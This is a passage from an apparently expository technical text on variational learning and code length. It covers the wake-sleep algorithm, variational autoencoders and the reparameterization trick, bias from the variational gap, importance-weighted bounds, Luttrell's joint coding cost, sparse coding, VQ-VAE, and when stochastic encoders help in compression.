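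If a unit never saves more bits in describing the input than its own activity takes to encode, the network stops using it. The unit's outgoing weights go to zero and its activity becomes the same for every input, so it carries no information and adds nothing to the code length. This helps when a network has more units than it needs, but in later networks the same process, called posterior collapse, can eliminate variables that should have been useful.

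Hinton and Zemel set the variance of the residuals by hand, and this number determines how much code is worth using. After a few trials they fixed it at 0.1, so each unit of squared error adds 5 nats, or 7.2 bits, to the description length. With a larger variance, each unit of error would add less, so using the hidden units to reduce error would save fewer bits.

### The wake-sleep algorithm

The exact formula for squared error depends on linear output units, so it does not extend to several layers of random binary units. In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) trained such networks with a simple rule that uses only the states of the two units each connection joins. They used the name *Helmholtz machine* for any network that fits a generative model by minimising free energy, partly because the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had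 proposed that perception uses generative models.

Every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and a logistic function of its weighted inputs gives the probability that it is on. The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the *wake* phase:

1. The encoder takes a real input and draws states for the hidden units, one layer at a time from the bottom up.
2. For each unit j, the decoder uses the states in the layer above to calculate p, the probability that j is on.
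3. Each decoder weight from a unit k to unit j changes in proportion to s_k(s_j − p), where s_k and s_j are the states that the encoder drew.

If both units are on and p is 0.7, the weight increases by 0.3 times the learning rate. The state of unit j took −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, to describe, and after the change it will take fewer bits next time. On average, the wake phase follows the gradient of the free energy with respect to the decoder's weights, because those weights do not affect the refund.

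In the *sleep* phase:

1. The decoder runs on its own, starting with the top layer, and draws states all the way down to an artificial input, which Hinton and colleagues call a fantasy.
2. For each hidden unit k, the encoder uses the states in the layer below to calculate q, the probability that k is on.
3. Each encoder weight from a unit j to unit k changes in proportion to s_j(s_k − q), which makes the encoder more likely to recover the states that produced the fantasy.

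The sleep phase minimises a different divergence from the one in the free energy. The free energy contains the relative entropy KL(encoder, posterior), an average over hidden states drawn from the encoder. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces the hidden states and then a fantasy x from them. Given x, those hidden states are a sample from the exact posterior, so raising the average of log q(h|x) reduces KL(posterior, encoder). The sleep phase also averages over fantasies rather than real data, and the two can differ greatly early in training.

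Hinton and colleagues accepted this mismatch because the correct gradient was hard to use. An unbiased estimate of it is easy to get, but the estimate becomes noisier as the network grows. Fantasies, the samples that the network generates, are easier to learn from because the hidden states that produced them are known and can serve as training targets.

The two divergences can lead to very different encoders. In the example with two 4-bit codewords, the factorial encoder with the lowest free energy almost always returns the same short codeword. The sleep phase instead trains the encoder to match each unit's own probability of being on, which is one half. Half the time, the encoder then turns on both units or neither, which takes 20 bits. The average message is 12 bits long and the refund is 2 bits, so the free energy is 10 bits instead of 4. A sleep phase can therefore increase the free energy.

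The algorithm worked reasonably well in practice. Hinton and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of handwritten digit, using 8 × 8 black-and-white images, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network encoded it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with at least 5.6% for a network trained on labels by back-propagation. The ten networks encoded a digit in 33.8 bits on average, including 3.3 bits to identify the network, compared with 59.0 bits when each pixel was coded by how often it is on.

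Frey, Hinton and Dayan, in *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?*, compared the Helmholtz machine with six other methods. Their Gibbs machine used the same kind of decoder but no encoder, and drew hidden states by a slow procedure that approaches the exact posterior. These are some of their results, in bits per test example:

| Data | Entropy | Mixture model | Gibbs machine | Helmholtz machine | Network without hidden units |
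|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clusters | 36.5 | 36.7 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| 20 causes acting together | 63.5 | 74.0 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| Single digits | unknown | 37.5 | too slow | 39.1 | 35.9 |

On the data with 20 causes, using an encoder raised the free energy by 1.3 bits but cut the training time from 240 hours to 3. Free energy includes the variational gap, so some of the increase may come from that gap rather than from a worse decoder. On the clustered data, the Helmholtz machine didn't learn that only one cause is active at a time. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because the Gibbs machine, which doesn't use one, did even worse. Frey and colleagues suggest building in groups of units that compete, as in the factorial vector quantizer. On digits, the network without hidden units gave the shortest descriptions, so learning hidden causes was not the best way to compress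 these images.

### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, found a way to train the encoder and decoder together on the free energy itself, provided that the hidden variables are continuous. In the usual *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each hidden variable. For each input, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every variable. The free energy, in nats, is

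F(x) = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) + expected value of −ln p(x|h)

where the sum runs over the hidden variables. The first part is the code cost after the refund. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 it comes to 2.31 nats, or 3.33 bits, the same as in the earlier calculation with a finite precision. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the variable then has the same distribution for every input. The second part is the expected reconstruction cost. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is a constant plus a multiple of the expected squared error.

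The difficulty is differentiating the second part. The encoder's weights determine the distribution of h, but drawing a random number from a distribution is not a step that back-propagation can pass through. The *sampling trick*, usually called the reparameterization trick, moves the randomness outside the network. Draw ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set

h = μ + σε

Now h is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so derivatives pass from the decoder through h into the encoder. The older method leaves h as a random draw and multiplies the cost of each draw by the derivative of ln q(h|x). Its estimates are also correct on average, but far noisier. For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and the cost is h², the derivative of the expected cost with respect to μ is 2. A single-sample estimate of it has a standard deviation of 0.2 with the trick and 10.7 with the older method.

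One training step takes a small batch of inputs, runs the encoder, draws ε, runs the decoder, and moves all the weights along the gradient of F. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough with batches of about 100. The trick doesn't apply directly to the original Helmholtz machine, because its binary units have no such differentiable formula.

Using a separate μ and σ for each variable makes the encoder factorial. Kingma and Welling assumed that the posterior would be approximately Gaussian with little correlation between the variables. Training can make this assumption true, because it also changes the decoder.

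### How the gap changes the decoder

Both terms of the free energy, F(x) = −log₂ p(x) + gap, depend on the decoder's weights. At the weights that give the data the highest probability, a small change barely affects the first term but may still reduce the gap. The free energy is therefore usually lowest at different weights.

Hinton and colleagues relied on this effect to argue that a factorial encoder can still work, because the wake phase adapts the decoder until its posterior is nearly factorial. Between two models that give the data equal probability, learning favours the one whose posterior is closer to the encoder's distribution. Frey and colleagues expected that models with a large gap "will generally be avoided".

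Because of this gap, a better model can have a higher free energy than a worse one. In the example of the two 4-bit codewords, the model's ideal code length is 3 bits, but a factorial encoder needs about 4. Suppose a second model has a single usable codeword of 3.5 bits for the same input. The second model gives the input a lower probability, but it has no gap, so its free energy is about half a bit lower.

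Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, cite *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) for the warning that joint training can confuse a better fit with a smaller gap. A model with one parameter shows how this biases an estimate. Let

x = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + noise

where h₁, h₂ and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the true weight is w = 1. The data have a variance of 3, and maximum likelihood recovers w = 1 if there are enough of them. But once x is known, a larger h₁ implies a smaller h₂, and their posterior correlation is −0.5. For an encoder that treats them as independent, the smallest possible gap is

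½ log₂ [(1 + w²)² / (1 + 2w²)]

which is 0.21 bits at w = 1. Adding this to the average of −log₂ p(x) and minimising the total gives w ≈ 0.77. The smaller weight reduces the gap by 0.10 bits and makes the fit 0.04 bits worse. The learned model generates data with a variance of about 2.19 instead of 3, and more data would not correct it.

If the two weights can differ, weights of √2 and 0 are a better solution. They give x exactly the same distribution as weights of 1 and 1, but the second variable has no effect on x, so the posterior is factorial and the gap disappears. Here the variational gap selects one of many descriptions that fit equally well, which the likelihood alone could not do. In linear networks with many outputs, this kind of selection can align hidden variables with principal components, as a later section explains.

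The early evidence for this effect on features is weaker than it looks. Hinton and colleagues trained a Helmholtz machine on 4 × 4 images of either vertical or horizontal bars. After training, the gap was only 0.08 bits, which they took as a sign that the gap term had forced a nearly factorial posterior. But in most of these images the visible bars already determine which causes must be present, so the true model has a small gap anyway. They also required the decoder's weights to the pixels to be positive, to encourage an interpretable solution. Without this constraint, the network still learned the correct distribution, but in a much more complicated way. The features therefore matched single bars partly because of the constraint and partly because of the short description.

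More recent tests start from data whose true model is known. *Joint-stochastic-approximation Autoencoders with Application to Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) describes one with two hidden variables whose posterior correlation is 0.66. The paper reports that a VAE with a factorial encoder failed to learn the data distribution, although its decoder could represent it. A different training method did much better with the same kind of encoder, so the restricted encoder was harmful only in combination with the variational bound.

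*The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) gives an example in which the decoder learns the wrong function. The data are generated by drawing z from a Gaussian and setting x = z² plus noise. For a large x, the posterior has two peaks, near √x and −√x, and a Gaussian encoder can't represent both. The decoder is a cubic polynomial in z, so it could learn z² exactly, but it learns a mostly linear function because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior, which the encoder can represent. The resulting model fits the data poorly, since a linear function of a Gaussian variable produces a symmetric bell curve, while squares are heavily skewed.

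Premkumar and Lucioni divide the gap into two parts. The *approximation gap* remains even if the encoder returns the best distribution of the permitted kind for every input. The *amortization gap* arises because one network serves all inputs and may not return the best distribution for each. They cite earlier work that often found the amortization gap to be larger, so allowing more complicated distributions may not be enough. As a remedy, they make the encoder a diffusion model, which builds up a complicated distribution through many small random steps. They present it as a proof of concept and do not claim that it beats the best Gaussian encoders.

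### Tighter bounds

Another way to reduce the bias is to keep the simple encoder and tighten the bound. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) found that the ordinary VAE objective can produce overly simple representations that leave part of the network's capacity unused. They instead drew K hidden states from the encoder, averaged the ratios p(x, h)/q(h|x), and took the logarithm of the average. With K = 1 this is the ELBO, and as K grows it approaches log p(x). In the two-codeword example with even choices, going from one draw to two reduces the expected cost from 2.5 to 2.458 bits, which halves the gap. Networks trained this way learned richer representations and assigned higher probability to test data.

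Rainforth and colleagues showed that a tighter bound helps the decoder but can harm the encoder. When K, the number of draws, is very large, the bound is close to log p(x) whatever the encoder returns, so it provides almost no information about how to improve the encoder. The encoder's average gradient shrinks as 1/K, while its random error shrinks only as 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, and by this rule 64 draws reduce it to an eighth of its value with one draw. For the decoder, the ratio eventually rises as √K.

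They tested this on MNIST, using 64 draws per image in every method. The last column gives the estimated log p(x) minus the 64-draw bound, so a smaller number means that the encoder suits the decoder better. Both columns are in nats per image:

| Training objective | Estimated log p(x) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ELBO, averaged over 64 draws | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| 64-draw bound for both networks | −84.52 | 1.59 |
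| 64-draw bound for the decoder, average of four 16-draw bounds for the encoder | −84.40 | 1.27 |

The ordinary ELBO gave the worst model of the data and the smallest remaining gap. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that it may have led to a simpler model, for which an encoder is easier to train. The bias towards matching posteriors would produce this result, although they did not examine what the hidden variables represented. Using different objectives for the two networks reduced the remaining gap without making the decoder worse. The difference in log p(x) between the last two rows is too small to be reliable.

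The wake-sleep algorithm also had separate objectives for its two networks, but only because the right gradient for the encoder was too noisy. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate the objectives to remove the bias. They model how drugs act in different patients. The decoder in these models is usually a set of differential equations, and its parameters are used to help decide doses, so a systematically wrong estimate matters more than it would in a network that only generates images.

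Their method still trains the encoder with the ordinary ELBO. To update the decoder, it draws several candidate hidden states for each patient from a distribution centred on the encoder's output, with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It then weights each candidate by its probability under the generative model divided by its probability of being drawn. The weighted candidates approximate a sample from the exact posterior. Rohleff and Schropp proved that, under their assumptions about the model, this procedure converges to points where the gradient of the true log-likelihood is zero, however well the encoder is trained. Using the ELBO for both steps also converges, but to stationary points of the ELBO, which in general are not maximum likelihood estimates.

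## Stochastic and deterministic encoders

Free energy subtracts the bits that a receiver recovers from the sender's random choice of hidden state. Without that subtraction, the encoder that uses the fewest bits is *deterministic*, meaning that it always gives the same hidden state for the same input. Stephen Luttrell, of Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, proposed training networks to minimize this larger number of bits in *A Unified Theory of Density Models and Auto-Encoders* (1997). He developed the theory in *Modelling the Probability Density of Markov Sources*, which he wrote in 1998 and posted online in 2006, after a journal had rejected it.

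### The joint coding cost

Luttrell treats the data and the network's own hidden layers as one source of symbols. The *external source* is the data, which produce an input x with probability P(x). The *internal source* is the encoder, which then produces a hidden state h with probability q(h|x). The generative model has to code the pair, and the average number of bits this takes is the *joint coding cost*:

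J = Σ P(x) Σ q(h|x) [−log₂ π(h) − log₂ p(x|h)]

This is the number of bits needed to send the code plus the number needed to reconstruct the input from it, with no bits subtracted. If there are several hidden layers, the sender codes the top layer with the prior, then each lower layer given the one above it, and finally the input.

In the Helmholtz machine, the encoder approximates the posterior of the generative model. Luttrell instead treated the encoder as part of what the generative model describes, so he found the name "recognition model" misleading and suggested "multilayer statistic".

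Averaged over the data, the three costs always come in the same order:

−log₂ p(x) ≤ free energy ≤ joint coding cost

The first difference is the variational gap. The second is the average entropy of the encoder's choice given the input, which is the average number of bits that bits-back coding recovers. This entropy can't be negative when the hidden states are discrete. Both differences are zero if the encoder is deterministic and the posterior gives probability 1 to the state it picks. Each input then has only one usable codeword, as happens when clusters lie far apart.

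The overlapping clusters at −1 and 1 have a gap of one kind or the other, depending on the encoder. In bits per value:

| Encoder | Variational gap | Encoder's entropy | Free energy | Joint coding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the nearer centre | 0.27 | 0 | 9.45 | 9.45 |
| Draws from the exact posterior | 0 | 0.51 | 9.18 | 9.69 |

The encoder with the lower free energy has the higher joint coding cost.

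### Hard and soft assignment

Suppose the decoder and prior are fixed, so that each hidden state h gives an input a codeword of length ℓ(h). The input's contribution to the joint coding cost is Σ q(h) ℓ(h), which is linear in the encoder's probabilities. A weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so the encoder minimizes this sum by putting all its probability on the state with the shortest codeword. It can choose at random without increasing the sum only if several codewords tie for shortest.

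Free energy adds the term Σ q(h) log₂ q(h), whose slope becomes infinitely steep as any q(h) approaches zero. Moving a little probability to an unused codeword therefore always lowers the free energy, however long that codeword is. With codewords of 3 and 4 bits, the minimum joint code length is 3 bits, while the minimum free energy is 2.415 bits.

The free energy and the joint coding cost are the same formula, average length minus T times the entropy of the choice, at temperatures T = 1 and T = 0. At T = 1, the best encoder uses the 3-bit codeword two thirds of the time. This rises to four fifths at T = 1/2 and 16/17 at T = 1/4. At T = 0, the encoder always uses that codeword, which is called a *hard* assignment. An encoder that spreads its probability over several codewords makes a *soft* assignment.

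The choice of objective also affects what the decoder learns. With hard assignment, the best decoder for the overlapping clusters has centres at about ±1.17 and too small a spread, the bias that Wallace had corrected. Its joint code length is 9.37 bits, but a decoder that ignores the label and uses a single Gaussian needs only 9.19. Minimising the joint code length would therefore merge the clusters, although the data do have two causes. The two-cluster model still has a slightly lower free energy than the single Gaussian. For two equally common clusters, naming the nearer one reduces the joint code length only if the centres are more than about three standard deviations apart.

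There is an exception to the rule that hard assignment minimises the cost without a refund. In *Self-Organising Stochastic Encoders* (2010), Luttrell draws from the same encoder n times and averages the reconstructions. The expected squared error is then

(1/n) × (average error of one draw) + (1 − 1/n) × (error of the average reconstruction)

The second part is not linear in the encoder's probabilities. Suppose the input is 0.5 and two units reconstruct it as 0 and 1. Always choosing the same unit gives a squared error of 0.25 however large n is, while choosing each with probability 1/2 gives an expected squared error of 0.25/n. Randomness helps here only because all n draws must come from one distribution. A sender who could set each draw separately would use each unit for exactly half the draws and make no error.

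### What joint coding builds

With a Gaussian decoder and one winning unit per layer, the joint description length is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus the code length, plus a constant. Vector quantization minimises only the first term. Including the code length creates a trade-off, because more active units reduce the error but take more bits to name. For a deep network, Luttrell derives a chain of vector quantizers, each encoding the output of the one below. Only the top layer needs a prior, and its code length matters less as the number of layers grows.

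Two of his results concern the features that such networks would learn. The first is an approximate derivation of Kohonen's *topographic map*, a network in which neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Suppose one stage turns the input into a code y, a second stage turns y into z, and the decoder sees only z. Several values of y can lead to the same z, so the decoder can't always recover y. Training reduces the resulting error by giving similar reconstructions to codes that are easily confused. If the second stage confuses only neighbouring codes, similar inputs end up with neighbouring codes. The derivation is only approximate because Kohonen's training rule does not minimise any objective.

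The second result applies to a tree of deterministic encoders. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, that separate encoders turn into y₁ and y₂. The sender codes y₁ and y₂ together, then x₁ given y₁ and x₂ given y₂. If every code fits its probabilities exactly, the total is

H(x₁) + H(x₂) − I(y₁; y₂)

where H is entropy and I is *mutual information*, the number of bits saved by coding two variables together instead of separately. The first two terms don't depend on the encoders. Training should therefore find features of each part that predict features of the other, such as the depth of a surface that runs through two neighbouring patches of an image. Luttrell notes that this includes a principle Becker and Hinton had used in 1992 to find surfaces in stereo images. But this result doesn't favour joint coding over free energy, because under these assumptions the two are equal.

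### Why pay for the hidden layers?

Luttrell acknowledged the objection that, if the aim is a good model of the data, the joint coding cost gives only an upper bound on the bits needed, and a looser one than free energy. He replied that modelling the data well should have no special priority. He considered it artificial to separate an external world from an internal one, and called an objective that gives all layers equal status "much more natural".

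This appeal to equal treatment is weak, because training can change the encoder but not the data. The joint code length is the entropy of the pairs (x, h) plus the extra bits due to an imperfect model of them. Those extra bits equal the free energy minus the constant entropy of the data. So if equal treatment means modelling the data and the encoder as accurately as possible, it amounts to minimizing free energy. Joint coding also counts the bits due to the encoder's randomness, which training can eliminate by making the encoder deterministic. Training can even make the encoder use only one hidden state, which makes the internal source trivial to model.

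His other reasons are more practical. Treating all layers alike lets an engineer build a large network from modules with the same structure. An autoencoder also has to keep information about each input, whereas a density model only has to capture how inputs are distributed. The joint coding cost connects the two tasks.

Lossy compression provides a better defence than any of these. *Multi-Sample Training for Neural Image Compression* (2022) points out that bits-back coding doesn't work for lossy compression. The receiver never learns the exact input, so it can't compute the probabilities with which the sender chose the hidden state, and it can't recover the random bits. With ordinary codes, the sender has to transmit the full code for the hidden state, and choosing that state at random wastes bits.

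### Does joint coding favour sparse codes?

Luttrell concluded that joint coding leads to *sparse* codes, while the objective of the Helmholtz machine makes it easier to form *distributed* ones. He splits the free energy into the expected reconstruction cost and the relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The relative entropy is smallest when the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, so it favours spreading probability over many states. The reconstruction cost instead favours states that suit the particular input. The joint coding cost includes the same reconstruction cost, but its second part depends only on how often each state occurs over the whole data set, so neither part rewards spreading the probability for a single input.

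The conclusion depends on what "sparse" means. In the 1997 version, Luttrell equates sparse codes with a network that has "a minimal amount of stochastic behaviour". Usually, a code is called sparse if only a few of many units are active for any one input. The two meanings agree if the code is a single winner, because spreading the probability then involves several units. They differ when many units act together. Twenty binary units that are each a fixed function of the input, and each on half the time, form a deterministic code that isn't sparse in the usual sense. An encoder that picks one of two cluster labels at random has only one active unit but isn't deterministic.

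Hinton and Zemel's inputs made of two halves allow a comparison of local and distributed codes. A local code with one pool of 169 competing units can identify each combination in 7.4 bits, and a distributed code with two pools of 13 units needs the same total, 3.7 + 3.7 bits. Both encoders are deterministic and both codes allow exact reconstruction of the input, so their joint coding costs are equal. The two pools would have an advantage only in the cost of describing the decoder.

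Luttrell also writes in one section that the second part of his objective encourages the network to use only one state, but in an appendix that it doesn't encourage any particular type of code. The first claim is right if the prior adapts to the encoder, because states that are used often then take fewer bits. The second is right if the prior is fixed and uniform, because every state then takes the same number of bits.

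His argument is still partly right. Without subtracting the bits recovered through bits-back coding, Frey and Hinton's distributed code would seem to need almost twice as many bits. Leaving them out penalizes codes that offer many nearly equivalent descriptions of an input, as distributed codes often do.

The prior is what makes a code sparse in the usual sense. In 1997, Lewicki and Sejnowski compared two priors on two-dimensional data with three main directions, one more than are needed to specify a point. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the input is (1, 1). Under a Gaussian prior, description length grows with the sum of the squared coefficients, so the shortest exact description uses all three directions, with coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. Under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails, it grows with the sum of their absolute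 values, so the shortest exact description uses only the third direction, with a coefficient of 1.41. Both encoders are deterministic, but only the one with the Laplacian prior gives a sparse code.

### The precision of a real-valued code

The ordering of the three code lengths assumes discrete hidden states. For a real-valued activity, the joint code length depends on the precision t, because joint coding recovers no bits to cancel the term −log₂ t.

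Dropping the precision term makes the comparison meaningless. In the earlier example of a Gaussian activity, the code length was 12.02 bits before the refund and 3.33 bits after it. Without the precision term, the length before the refund appears to be only 2.05 bits, which is less than the length after it, so the refund becomes negative.

A deterministic encoder that neither rounds its outputs nor adds noise can send an unlimited amount of information. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) makes this point about the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder. In principle, the digits of a single real number could encode a whole image.

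Suppose the encoder rounds an activity to a multiple of Δ, and the decoder multiplies it by a weight w to predict one output with noise of standard deviation σ. Halving Δ takes one more bit but reduces the rounding error. If the prior hardly varies within one step, the total description length is smallest at Δ = σ√12/w, where the output error from rounding has the same variance as the decoder's noise. A Gaussian encoder with bits-back coding does best when its own standard deviation is σ/w, which causes an output error of the same variance. The rounded code then takes about 0.25 bits more per hidden variable, a modest increase that depends on choosing Δ well.

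### One best estimate: classical sparse coding

The best-known deterministic code of this kind came from a study of vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges and bars at a particular position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether searching for sparse descriptions of natural images would produce units with similar properties.

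They describe an image as a sum of basis functions, which are small patterns that play the part of the decoder's weights, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. The cost is

squared error + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where λ and σ are constants and S is a function such as log(1 + x²) or |x|. For each image, the algorithm finds the single set of coefficients with the lowest cost. It then changes the basis functions slightly to reduce the squared error with those coefficients. Olshausen and Field note that S can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior, which for log(1 + x²) is a Cauchy distribution. Read this way, their objective is a joint coding cost with a hard assignment and no precision term.

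Because of the missing term, nothing in the objective stops the coefficients from shrinking. Doubling every basis function and halving every coefficient reduces S without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring S as close to zero as one likes, while the basis functions grew without limit. A full count of bits would prevent this, because each time a coefficient is halved, it must be specified twice as precisely to reproduce the image equally well. That takes one more bit each time, while the reduction in S shrinks towards zero. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the length of each basis function during training to keep the variance of all the coefficients equal. A variational autoencoder doesn't need this rule, because shrinking the coefficients would also require less noise, and with less noise fewer bits are recovered.

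They trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the functions were small, oriented patterns, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. With bins of width 0.04, the entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 bits for the initial random functions to 4.0 bits after training. Narrower bins would raise both figures by about the same amount, so only the difference is informative.

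The algorithm also recovered the true components of artificial images built from sparse patterns, even when the patterns overlapped. This is fairly good evidence that a deterministic encoder with a suitable prior can find the causes of its data, though the images had the sparse structure that the cost function assumes.

### Discrete codes

Another way to avoid the precision problem is to make the hidden state discrete. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the *VQ-VAE*, a deep network built around vector quantization:

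1. The encoder turns the input into a vector, or for an image into a grid of vectors.
2. The network replaces each vector with the nearest of K stored vectors, whose index is the hidden state.
3. The decoder reconstructs the input from the stored vectors.

With a uniform prior, each index takes log₂ K bits, or 9 bits if K is 512. Because the choice is deterministic, no bits are recovered, and the free energy equals the joint description length. The code length is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The cap on the number of indices limits the code, as in Hinton and Zemel's account of vector quantization, but a grid of indices allows far more distinct codes than a single winner.

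People disagree about whether the VQ-VAE is a variational autoencoder. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* presents it as one, while *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2019) calls it neither stochastic nor variational. The free energy formula holds for an encoder that gives one state probability 1, so the bound is valid, but such an encoder gets no saving from alternative codes. Researchers usually fit a second model to the indices after training. This model captures how often each index occurs and how the indices depend on one another, so it can reduce the code length below log₂ K bits.

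Choosing the nearest vector, like rounding, has no useful derivative, so back-propagation can't pass through it. Flamich and Gündüz describe two common ways to train despite this in learned compression. One treats rounding during training as if it left its input unchanged. The other adds uniform noise during training and switches to rounding afterwards, so the encoder is stochastic only while it is being trained.

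### Autoencoders without noise

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether a variational autoencoder needs its randomness. In the usual Gaussian version, the only random step adds noise to the decoder's input. They argued that this noise helps mainly by making the decoder smoother, so that similar hidden states give similar outputs.

For small noise, the expected squared error is approximately

‖x − g(μ)‖² + Σ σᵢ² ‖∂g/∂hᵢ‖²

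where g is the decoder, μ the encoder's mean and σᵢ the noise in hidden variable i. The second part penalises a decoder that is sensitive to its inputs. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives a penalty of this kind for a family of variational autoencoders with an adjustable weight on the code cost. Its deterministic approximation produced samples of similar quality to the original's.

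Ghosh and colleagues removed the noise and trained on the reconstruction error plus two penalties. One is half the squared size of the code, which is the only part of the code's description length that still varies when the noise is constant. They say it is needed "to prevent unbounded optimization". The other limits the decoder, for instance by penalising large weights or dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor (spectral normalization). The first penalty isn't enough without the second, because the codes could shrink while the decoder's weights grew, as in the scaling argument above.

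A network trained this way has no prior to draw new samples from, so Ghosh and colleagues fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the codes after training. They did the same for the other models. The table gives each model's Fréchet Inception Distance on MNIST, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA). This score compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
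|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 17.66 | 103.78 | 45.52 |
| The same with constant noise | 17.87 | 86.64 | 49.30 |
| No noise, spectral normalization | 11.74 | 75.30 | 40.95 |
| No noise, no penalties | 10.66 | 76.47 | 45.10 |

Even the plain autoencoder in the last row did as well as the variational one or better. *Variational Autoencoders Without the Variation* (2022) also remarks on its "surprisingly good performance". But this performance depends heavily on the mixture. With a single Gaussian fitted to the codes instead, the plain autoencoder's score worsened to 58.73 on MNIST and 127.85 on CelebA.

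These scores measure how realistic the images look, not how many bits they take to encode. The plain autoencoder has no definite code length until someone chooses a precision, so it can score well even if its code is very long. The experiments show that noise isn't necessary for good samples, but not that deterministic codes describe the data as briefly as stochastic ones.

In another test, Ghosh and colleagues generated molecules as strings that must follow a grammar. The deterministic model produced valid molecules 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the variational one. But a model with constant noise reached 76%, so removing the noise doesn't seem to explain the improvement. It may come from no longer letting the encoder set its own noise level.

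Ghose, Rashwan and Poupart (2020), in *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models*, reintroduced some randomness through batch normalization. This rescales each activity using the other inputs in the same training batch, so an input's code depends on which inputs share its batch. Together with a term that rewards high entropy in the codes, this was enough to match variational autoencoders.

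### When randomness helps

In lossy compression, the usual goal is to minimize a weighted sum of bits and distortion. *On the advantages of stochastic encoders* (Theis and Agustsson, 2021) proves that a deterministic system can always do at least as well as a stochastic one on this measure. Suppose the encoder and decoder share a random number u. The expected sum is an average over u, so at least one value of u gives a sum no higher than the average. Fixing u at that value makes the system deterministic.

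The theorem doesn't conflict with the savings from bits-back coding, because it lets the deterministic system use a different code and decoder. In the two-codeword example, that system could replace both codewords with a single shorter one. Bits-back coding is useful when such a replacement is infeasible, as it is for a network with 2^60 hidden states.

The theorem doesn't cover every goal, though. If the goal is to minimize the number of bits at a fixed level of distortion, randomly switching between two deterministic systems can beat either of them. Randomness helps much more if the reconstructions must also be realistic, meaning that they follow the same distribution as the data. Theis and Agustsson show this for points spread evenly around a circle and encoded with at most one bit each.

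- A deterministic encoder can say which half of the circle the point is in. To cover the circle evenly, the decoder then has to pick a random point in that half. The average distortion, measured as half the squared distance, is 1 − 4/π², or 0.595.
- A stochastic encoder can first rotate the dividing line by a random angle that the decoder also knows. The decoder's point is then always within 90 degrees of the true one, with every angle in that range equally likely. The average distortion is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363.

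The second figure is 38.9% lower than the first, which no deterministic encoder can beat. The encoder and decoder must share their random numbers. If they use separate ones, requiring realistic outputs at least doubles the squared error compared with a system that only minimises error. The example codes one point at a time, and Theis and Agustsson leave open whether the advantage remains when a system codes many points together.

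In their 2026 survey, Flamich and Gündüz treat realism as one of the main reasons to use random codes. They also describe a fast way to send a noisy real number. The sender and receiver share a random number u between −½ and ½. To send x, the sender transmits x + u rounded to the nearest integer, and the receiver subtracts u. For x = 2.3 and u = 0.4, the sender transmits 3 and the receiver gets 2.6. Over all values of u, the error is uniform between −½ and ½, whatever x is. The width of the noise sets the precision, and the number of bits stays within a constant of the information the noisy value carries about x. Also scaling the rounding grid randomly can turn the uniform error into a Gaussian one, like the noise in a variational autoencoder.

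They also describe uses in which the goal is the random output. Differential privacy requires noise that hides an individual's data, so a system that sends the noisy value needs a stochastic encoder by definition. In remote reinforcement learning, a controller guides a distant machine that only needs some action drawn from the right distribution. Sending such a sample took a twelfth as much communication as sending the chosen action directly.

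Flamich and Gündüz doubt that the fast method can be extended efficiently to most distributions over several variables, which limits its use in networks with many hidden variables.

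## How many bits the hidden variables carry

Two networks can have the same free energy even when one network's hidden variables carry a lot of information about the input and the other's carry none. To tell them apart, we have to look at the two parts of the free energy separately.

The *rate*, R, is the average number of bits needed to send the hidden variables, minus the bits recovered by bits-back coding. It equals the average relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The *distortion*, D, is the average number of bits needed to reconstruct the data once the hidden variables are known, and the free energy is R + D.

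Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, took this pair from the theory of lossy compression and used it to bracket I, the information that the hidden state carries about the input:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

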